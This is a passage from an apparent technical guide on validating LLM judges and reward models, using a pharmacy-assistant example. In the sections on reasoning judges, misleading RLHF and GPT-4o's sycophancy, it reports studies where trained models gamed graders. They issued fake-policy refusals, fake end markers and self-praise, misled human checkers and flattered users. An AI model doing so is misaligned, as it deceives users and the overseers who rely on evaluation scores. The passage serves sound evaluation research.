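These tests treat each human label as the annotator's full opinion. But an annotator choosing between "appropriate" and "inappropriate" may find either reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such tasks indeterminate. Unlike ordinary disagreement, rating indeterminacy can occur within a single careful rater. It also differs from having no opinion, since the rater has considered the answer and found that two labels fit.

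A forced choice hides this. Take an answer that mentions the kidney risk only in its last line, and suppose the chain collects 100 human ratings and runs two judges 100 times each. The table shows which labels they consider reasonable and what they choose when they must pick one:

| | Only "inappropriate" | Only "appropriate" | Either | Choose "inappropriate" when forced | Consider "inappropriate" reasonable |
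|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Judge 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Judge 2 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Judge 1's assessment of the answer is identical to the people's. It looks worse in a forced-choice test because, when both labels fit, it usually picks "inappropriate" and people usually don't. Judge 2 matches people's forced choices perfectly, so the usual test would select it, but its ratings reflect none of their uncertainty. If the chain's policy is to hold back any answer that at least half of raters could reasonably call inappropriate, it would hold this one back based on ratings from people or judge 1, but release it based on judge 2's.

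Guerdan and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they had five commercial LLMs rate the toxicity of comments from a public dataset. The usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after allowing for raters who could reasonably have given more than one answer. They tested only five models on one dataset, so the size of the loss may not carry over to other tasks. Most existing datasets also contain only forced choices, so anyone who reanalyzes them has to make assumptions about how undecided raters picked.

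The chain can avoid those assumptions in new data by letting annotators tick every label they consider reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option and telling them to use it whenever both labels fit. It should give the judge the same options. This will rarely matter for factual correctness, since a claim like "can raise blood pressure" is either true or false, but it will matter much more for appropriateness.

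### Tests with checkable answers

Researchers can test a grader without relying on anyone's preference when a program or an expert can verify the answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *JudgeBench*, by having GPT-4o answer hard questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge several times each and keeping 350 pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style gave little indication of which was right.

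Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and had to be right consistently, so random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4o picked the right answer in 57% of the pairs, and the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, did so in 81%. Tan and colleagues describe results like GPT-4o's as barely better than guessing, which is too harsh given that baseline.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date. The more lasting finding is that judging was about as hard for the models as solving. GPT-4o solved 55% of the underlying problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% and judged 64% correctly. Solving and judging rates differed more within individual subjects, as models were generally better at judging than solving in mathematics but worse in coding.

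In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined the same connection question by question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, then judged whether models' responses to these and to 40 reasoning and mathematics questions were correct. When GPT-4o compared responses using its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.86 on questions it could answer but only 0.16 on questions it couldn't, where a developer would most want help.

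Expert-written references largely solved this. With them, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could judge better than GPT-4o without them. But the judges also followed bad references. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with one the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Bad references also occur by accident. Of MT-Bench's 40 reference answers for reasoning and mathematics questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid steps.

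Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict, so their figures for judges cover only the clearer cases. The chain can apply the main remedy cheaply by having a pharmacist write one correct answer to the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, which the judge then uses to grade every other answer to that question.

Reward models are used to train other models, so they also need to be tested on how well the models they train perform. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called PPE from 16,038 human preferences and a large set of responses with checkable answers. They then trained a separate copy of one small language model with each of nine reward models, and collected 12,190 votes from users who compared the resulting models without knowing which was which.

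Accuracy on the human preferences predicted users' ranking of the trained models better than any other measure, including accuracy on the checkable answers. The benchmark's correlation with the final ranking reached 0.77. One reward model, InternLM2-20B, was slightly better than its smaller version at recognizing correct answers (63% against 60%), but users clearly preferred the model trained with the smaller one. Frick and colleagues explain that correctness and preference don't always align. The study covered only nine reward models and one training method, so the correlation is uncertain. The final ranking was also based on users' preferences, so the study shows how to choose a reward model that will please users. A chain that wants correct medical answers would have to rerun the comparison with correctness as the outcome.

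### Consistent judges and inconsistent people

Some tests avoid human labels by checking whether a judge contradicts itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. SAGE measures the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changes with the order, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking.

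Even the best judges of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of pairs in the harder half of the test, where one model wrote all six answers. Asking a judge to write its own rubric before comparing the answers reduced order effects by 16% and incoherent rankings by 11%. Human raters did no better on complex tasks, where they were inconsistent on 33% of pairs and would have had to change an average of 6.5 of their 30 verdicts to be consistent. Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard.

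The human results support that warning about reliability, but SAGE can't replace human labels, because a judge could pass by applying a bad rule consistently. Feng and colleagues defend SAGE partly by showing that its scores correlate strongly (0.79 to 0.89) with results on two labeled benchmarks, so their argument still depends on those benchmarks' labels.

Scoring answers one at a time has a different weakness, because a judge may give the same answer different scores from run to run. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate the same responses ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score in only 70% to 80% of runs. Scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B gave the better response a higher score in 50% of pairs and gave both the same score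 in another 43%.

Much of the lost detail can be recovered from the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score just before it prints one. A developer can average the possible scores, using those probabilities as weights. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 10% chance of a 7, a 70% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 9, and gives answer B chances of 5%, 55% and 40%. It would usually print 8 for either answer, but the weighted scores are 8.1 for A and 8.35 for B. Weighted scores matched or beat printed ones in most of the comparisons by Girrbach and colleagues, and they don't change from run to run.

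LLM judges can also agree with one another for reasons that people don't share. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyze free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then scored how comprehensive each step of the analysis was, compared with the court's own reasoning. Agreement (alpha) was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

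The first half of that conclusion holds only for comprehensiveness, since the judges' alpha for conciseness was 0.08. The second half may be too strong. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and Raina and colleagues attribute their low alpha to nearly all scores being 4 or 5. But scores that vary so little are a poor standard for testing a judge. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's score, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect judge could then be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.48, so a correlation of 0.33 is a good part of what was possible.

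The students and the judges ranked the study's three prompts in the same order, so these judges may be good enough to choose between prompts but not to grade a single analysis. With 22 cases and three students, the study is too small to support much more than that.

### Calibration to choices and to correctness

A grader can rank answers well but still assign probabilities that are far too high or too low. To check a reward model's calibration, a developer collects new comparisons, groups them by the probability the model gives to the higher-scoring answer, and counts how often annotators chose that answer in each group.

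The numbers below are invented. They describe 1,000 pairs of answers from the pharmacy assistant, 200 in each row, where each pair contains one factually correct answer and one incorrect one:

| Predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer | Observed preference | Prediction after halving all reward differences | Higher-scoring answer was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 53% | 52% |
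| 65% | 57% | 58% | 55% |
| 75% | 64% | 63% | 56% |
| 85% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
| 95% | 80% | 81% | 45% |

The model is overconfident because its reward differences are too large. When it predicts that 95% of annotators will choose an answer, only 80% do, and across the five rows its predictions are off by an average of 10 points. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a reward difference of 2.94 into a prediction of 95%, and a difference of 1.47, half as large, into 81%. Dividing every difference by 2 brings all the predictions within about a point of the actual percentages.

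Halving the differences doesn't change which answer scores higher, so the model still picks the annotators' favorite in 65% of pairs. Gehrmann warned that accuracy-only benchmarks can miss this kind of fault. To measure overconfidence, Frick and colleagues also report a Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. For a 95% prediction, the squared gap is 0.0025 if it comes true and 0.9025 if it fails.

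After the repair, the model is well calibrated to people's choices, but the last column shows that where it is most confident of their preference, the answer they prefer is wrong more often than right. This could happen if short, reassuring answers score highest. Collecting more preferences could not reveal the problem, so the chain has to compare the scores with verdicts that pharmacists have checked.

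If the share of correct answers rose steadily with the score, the chain could convert each score into a probability of correctness. In this table the share rises and then falls, so no rescaling that keeps the order of the scores will work, and the chain needs a separate grader for correctness. The same check applies to an LLM judge that states its confidence. About 90% of the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence should match the checked facts if the chain uses that number as the probability that a verdict is correct, or annotators' choices if it uses the number to predict those.

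### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

If the chain only needs to know what share of answers are correct, it may not care about single verdicts. But the share that a judge passes is usually a biased estimate of the share that are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this bias using sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of incorrect answers that it fails. The chain can estimate both from a calibration set, a sample that people and the judge have each graded.

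The judge passes most of the correct answers and, by mistake, some of the incorrect ones:

observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and passes 80% of the answers from a new version of the assistant and 70% from the old one. The corrected rates are:

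- new version: (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.60 = 83%
- old version: (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.60 = 67%

The judge's errors had shrunk a 17-point gap to 10 points. The denominator, which statisticians call J, measures how informative the verdicts are. J is 1 when the judge makes no errors and 0 when it passes correct and incorrect answers equally often, in which case no correction is possible.

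The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one. If the judge graded 1,000 answers, the raw 80% has a margin of about 2.5 points. If the chain estimated sensitivity from 100 correct answers and specificity from 100 incorrect ones, the corrected 83% has a margin of about 9.5 points, or a range of 74% to 93%. Reporting the corrected rate with the raw rate's margin therefore overstates its precision.

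The calculation also assumed that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both versions. Suppose the new version's mistakes are more fluent, and the judge catches only 40% of them. The corrected rate for the new version is then (0.80 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.40 − 1), or 67%. This is the same as for the old version, so the apparent improvement came entirely from the judge missing a larger share of the new version's mistakes.

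*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends against sharing one calibration set between models by default. Its checklist calls for reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and the difference in J between the compared models. If that difference is large or clearly not zero, the models need separate calibration sets. The paper also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can rank the wrong one higher.

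A judge's error rates can also vary within one model's answers. For example, the judge may be nearly perfect on questions about opening hours but poor on questions about drug interactions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of answers. Without such groups, a correction fitted on one week's easy questions will be wrong when applied to harder questions in a later week.

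### Deciding how many human ratings to buy

Another correction needs no assumption about error rates. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, people label a random sample of the very answers that the judge has graded. The estimate is the judge's average over all the answers, plus the average difference between the human label and the judge's on the sample:

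estimate = judge's average on everything + average of (human − judge) on the sample

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Pharmacists label a random 200 of them and pass 167, while the judge passes 160 of the same 200. The pharmacists' pass rate is 7/200, or 3.5 points, higher, so we add 3.5 points to the judge's 80% and estimate that pharmacists would pass 83.5% of all the answers. Because the sample is random, this estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, although a bad judge makes it less precise.

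A mediocre judge may add little. With the sensitivity and specificity from the previous example, the margin here is about 5.0 points, compared with 5.2 if the chain had used only the 200 pharmacist labels. The judge and the pharmacists differ on about 13% of answers, and those differences vary almost as much as the labels do.

Kim makes better use of the same verdicts by first converting each one into the best available prediction of the human label. Pharmacists would pass about 94% of the answers that the judge passes and 42% of those it fails, so the prediction is 0.94 for a pass and 0.42 for a fail, instead of 1 and 0. The 200 pharmacist labels are then about as informative as 290 would be without the judge.

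Kim's main contribution is to work this out before the study starts. In the first stage of the design, the judge rates every answer. In the second, people rate a random subset, with chances that the researcher sets. The number of human ratings needed depends on R², the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge can predict. If n* is the number that would be enough without a judge, and N is the number of answers the judge rates, then:

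human ratings needed = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

With n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and N = 2,000, the number of human labels needed is 2,000 / (1 + 9/0.3), or 65. If the judge rates only 400 answers, the number rises to 93. Judge ratings cost little, but adding more of them cannot reduce the number of human labels below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

An R² of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of 0.84 between judge and human ratings. In Narayanan's study of summaries, the largest judge's ratings had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality being rated, so its R² was between 0.18 and 0.37. It could save a researcher at most 18% to 37% of the expert ratings on those qualities.

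Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no better than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of human labels by more than half. Suppose, for example, that the assistant is right on 90% of questions and the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. In the judge's best case, all its errors are rejections of correct answers. R² is then 0.44, so the saving is at most 44%. If half of its errors are acceptances of wrong answers, R² drops to 0.20. When nearly all answers are correct, even a few mistaken verdicts make it hard to pick out the wrong answers. The limit applies most directly to the newest models, for which a clearly better judge may not exist.

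Researchers can reduce the number of human ratings they need a little further by collecting more of them where the judge predicts those ratings badly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge rates two groups of 500 answers, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The smallest design that matches 200 human ratings uses 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. The reduction reached 13% when the judge was excellent on one group and nearly useless on the other, but was barely 2% when the judge's accuracy differed less between groups.

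The formula needs an estimate of R² from a pilot study. If the pilot makes the judge look better than it is, the chain will buy too few ratings and its margin of error will be wider than planned. Random selection matters even more, because the estimate depends on knowing each answer's chance of being selected, and those chances are unknown if a manager picks which answers the pharmacists see.

### Errors that every correction inherits

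Each of these methods moves the judge's results toward the human labels, whether or not the labels are right. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the chain's customers label a sample of them for factual correctness. They accept every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, so their pass rate is 85%, while a judge that makes no mistakes passes 70%.

When measured against the customers' labels, this perfect judge seems to have a sensitivity of 700/850, or 0.82, and a specificity of 1. The correction gives (0.70 + 1 − 1) / 0.82, or 85%. Prediction-powered inference also gives 85%, because the customers' labels average 15 points higher than the judge's. Both methods replace the correct estimate of 70% with a wrong one, and a larger sample would only narrow the margin of error around 85%.

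The researchers who propose these methods acknowledge the dependence to different degrees. Kim assumes from the start that human ratings are the gold standard. Omar and colleagues say their test can't detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators. Guerdan and colleagues warn that flaws in how people give ratings, such as forced choices, carry over into prediction-powered inference and Bradley-Terry rankings.

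The chain can adjust the correctness figure if it uses planted errors to measure how often its annotators err. If customers accept all the correct answers in the planted set and catch half of the errors, their sensitivity is 1 and their specificity is 0.5. Applying the same formula to the customers instead of the judge gives (0.85 + 0.5 − 1) / (1 + 0.5 − 1), or 70%. This works because drug references establish which planted answers are wrong, but it also requires customers to catch real errors about as often as planted ones. Appropriateness has no such reference, so a corrected pass rate of 85% estimates the share of answers the panel would accept if its members read them all.

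## Keeping the standard sound during training

The pharmacy chain validated its grader on answers that its current assistant writes. Training changes those answers, and it favors whatever the grader overrates.

Suppose the reward model scores almost every ordinary answer sensibly, but one answer in 1,000 gets an undeserved top score because it contains a line such as "a pharmacist has approved this advice." A random sample of 300 answers has a 74% chance of including none of these, so the chain would probably find nothing wrong. If the assistant then writes 1,000 answers to each question and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, the flaw that affected 0.1% of ordinary answers will appear in about 63% of the chosen ones, because that is the chance that at least one of the 1,000 contains such a line. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because each step makes high-scoring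 answers more common.

### The overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as this pressure grows. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored the language models' answers.

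They used two methods of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, as in the example above. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold score followed a different curve for each:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the distance between the optimized model and the starting model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under the optimized model than under the starting model. The constant α sets how fast quality improves, and β sets how fast that improvement diminishes. Both can depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

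For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score is 0.75 at a distance of 1, which corresponds to picking the best of about 6 answers. It peaks at 1.00 at a distance of 2 (the best of about 148) and falls back to 0.75 at a distance of 3 (the best of about 22,000). The smaller reward model's score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving.

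Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the decline. Choosing answers partly because an error raised their scores wastes some of the effort, but under ordinary assumptions about the errors, quality should still rise.

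Because the gold standard was a model, the curves show how a small model's scores diverge from a larger model's. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't capture the gap between labels and what people want.

Later work extended the curves but still used a model, rather than people, as the standard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and measured the results against GPT-4's choices. Correcting for length didn't eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

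Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far training can usefully go with a given amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

With 10,000 comparisons, ln M is 9.2, and with 100,000 it is 11.5. Ten times as much data therefore raises the achievable gain by only about 12% and allows only slightly more drift from the starting model. The formula closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. The full version multiplies M by the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt, which a developer would have to estimate. The result is more useful for adjusting a drift limit when the data grows than for setting the limit initially.

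### Judges that reason before they score

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could actively manipulate a grader. Liu, Yu and colleagues reported this kind of manipulation in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it scores an answer from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller judges, some of which gave a score directly while others reasoned first. They then used each judge's scores to train small language models.

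Almost all the trained models eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that had trained them. The gold judge's scores depended on the type of judge. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha on a fixed test:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 0.88 | Fell by the end |
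| 14B, scores directly with the gold judge's rubrics | 0.90 | Similar failure |
| 8B, reasons, but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Similar failure |
| 4B, reasons, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasons, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |

A developer who chose a judge by its agreement on the fixed test would have picked the second one. Larger direct judges delayed the failure but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty on drift.

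The models' outputs cast doubt on the apparent success of the last two judges. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. When a user asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model refused, citing a made-up platform policy against writing essays. It then added an end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and the text of the policy. The gold judge kept giving such outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to counter this strategy.

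The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a different model, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with a baseline system's answer. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), both leading models in 2025. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2% on them. This second model inserted fake end markers and invented extra requirements that its own answer met.

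The model got these scores by exploiting LLM judges, not by writing better. No human panel graded the outputs, but a refusal is clearly a poor essay. The other two language models in the study scored lower on Arena-Hard, so training against a reasoning judge doesn't always produce a trick that works this widely.

The gold judge's scores kept rising only when the training judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. The smaller judges probably learned its weaknesses too, so the same tricks worked on them and on the gold judge. A second judge therefore offers little protection against such tricks if it learned from the same source as the first.

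### Answers that persuade people

Training can also produce wrong answers that people accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check language models' answers from before and after training. In one task, 35 readers had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage was correct. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. To earn the reward during training, a program only had to pass the two simplest tests.

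| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built on chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed correctness. The trained reading models made up more convincing evidence, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' tests. People spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning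 in general.

Researchers who later examined the code found serious flaws in the reading experiments. The reward models were never given the passage, and the language model was given only the beginning of it. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that more than 86% lacked the information needed to answer the question. Because the language model usually had no way to find the right answer and the reward model had no way to identify it, training could reward little except answers that sounded right.

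The researchers reran the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Correctness rose to over 70%. In the original setup it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the original decline in correctness also depended on the older model or its prompts.

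The first author and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They said that people with little time can't check a long passage either, that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that they had never prompted or trained a model to deceive people, or rewarded one for doing so. This is a fair defense of using a reward model that can't check facts, since many of the pharmacy chain's customers can't check them either, but a weaker defense of asking the language model about text it had never seen. The original paper called its setup standard and mentioned neither limit.

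In the study's human tests, which still stand, people did accept these particular models' wrong answers more often after training. But the study is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that the effect is usually so large. The critics didn't repeat the human tests, the version with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, though they found that about a third of the programming problem descriptions had also been cut short. Zhu and colleagues found that Tulu 3.1's wrong answers became more convincing after preference training, which is separate evidence for the general risk, although their raters were mostly LLMs.

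### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

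The update did well on OpenAI's test datasets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

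The users who approved may not have been wrong. If a thumbs-up means "I like this reply," they were the best judges of that. OpenAI's error was to treat their liking a reply as evidence that the model was serving them well. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports this reading. In it, the company blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

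Some of the approval was probably also mistaken. A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan, mistakenly believing it is an honest assessment, might withdraw the rating on learning that the model praises almost every plan. Another user may know this and enjoy the praise anyway. Both give the same rating, so the number of mistaken users can't be determined from the ratings. The pharmacy chain could separate the two cases by telling customers who liked answer A about the kidney risk and asking them to rate it again.

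Sycophancy has persisted in newer models. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to a 2026 analysis quoted by the software developer Willison. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. An automatic classifier made these judgments, so the figures depend partly on how well it recognizes sycophancy.

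### When removing one bias strengthens another

A natural response to a biased reward model is to subtract the bias from its scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that training may then exploit another bias instead. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model and a penalty on length. At the strongest setting, every extra 100 tokens (short pieces of text) cost an answer 8 points. The averages changed as follows:

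| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty didn't change accuracy on a multiple-choice test, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. The mechanism is less clear; Lamparth and colleagues think the pressure moved from length to confidence, but shorter answers may also have left the model less room for reasoning.

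The paper also proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from a substitution. The reason is that the outcome depends on the model in training, which didn't write those answers. With a penalty of strength β on drift, the ideal result of training is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the chain's corrected reward model gives careful answers 2 points and curt, overconfident ones 3 points, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of an overconfident answer by e, about 2.72. An assistant that starts with 1% overconfident answers ends with 2.7%, but one that starts with 40% ends with 64%. The reward model and its score on the fixed test are the same in both cases.

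In the proof, Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting models for which the same correction has four different results, while everything measurable on the fixed test stays identical. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the test. The results can be told apart only by comparing the outputs of a model trained with the correction and a model trained without it:

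| | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| **True quality rises** | Successful removal | Improvement with a side effect |
| **True quality falls** | Overcorrection | Substitution |

This comparison still requires someone to measure true quality on the new outputs, and it covers only the biases the developer thought to track. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to confirm that a bias had been successfully removed. Twelve showed better quality in a trained model's outputs but did not measure the other biases that might have changed.

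Length and flattery may be linked in the same way. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor flattery, although it had no clear effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

### Safeguards for the pharmacy assistant

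The chain's main protection is to collect fresh human labels on the answers its assistant writes during training and update the reward model with them. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, moving a distance of 4 in one round gives a gold score of 4 × (1 − 0.5 × ln 4), or 1.23. Two rounds of distance 2, with a new reward model in between, give 2 × 2 × (1 − 0.5 × ln 2), or 2.61. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which the researchers didn't test. It also assumes that the labels are right. Pharmacists should therefore label the answers for correctness, because customers may accept errors that training has made more persuasive.

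The chain also needs a grader that plays no part in training and whose labels come from a different source than the reward model's. Repeatedly choosing the version of the assistant that scores best on this held-out grader still optimizes against it. GPT-4.1's high scores for made-up requirements show that an unrelated judge can also fail, so someone should read a random sample of answers at every stage, especially after a sudden jump in scores. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge's scores began to climb steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps, as the model learned the trick.

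Delayed judgments can reveal problems that an immediate rating misses. A week after the conversation, the chain could ask customers whether they had spoken to a pharmacist, what they had taken and whether they would still want the same answer. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o incident that it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it reported no results. But many customers won't reply to a later survey, few will notice early kidney damage, and tastes can change with use, so the chain also has to keep its medical standard fixed.

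The chain should track several biases together, including some it isn't trying to correct. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained model's outputs, and repeating the test with a second starting model. To measure sycophancy, the chain can have test customers state something false, such as "ibuprofen can't affect blood pressure," and count how often the assistant agrees.

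Finally, the chain should decide before training when to stop. A limit on drift helps, but Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty worked much like stopping early, and it didn't save the models that Liu and colleagues trained with direct judges. The rule should therefore depend on checked answers. Suppose the chain will go back to an earlier version if correctness clearly falls or if the assistant agrees with more than 10% of false claims. These invented results come from 600 new answers at each stage, plus a separate set of false claims:

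| Training steps | Reward model's score | Held-out judge's pass rate | Correct according to pharmacists | Average words | Agrees with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 78% | 80% | 120 | 8% |
| 200 | 1.1 | 85% | 88% | 110 | 9% |
| 400 | 1.9 | 89% | 89% | 85 | 14% |
| 600 | 2.6 | 93% | 81% | 60 | 27% |

The last version scores best on both automatic measures, but its correctness, as judged by the pharmacists, falls by 8 points between steps 400 and 600. The margin of error is about 4 points, so the last version is clearly worse. The version at step 400 is as accurate as the one at step 200 but breaks the limit on agreeing with false claims, so the chain should go back to step 200. With only 100 answers per stage, the margin would be about 10 points, and the drop in correctness could have been due to chance.

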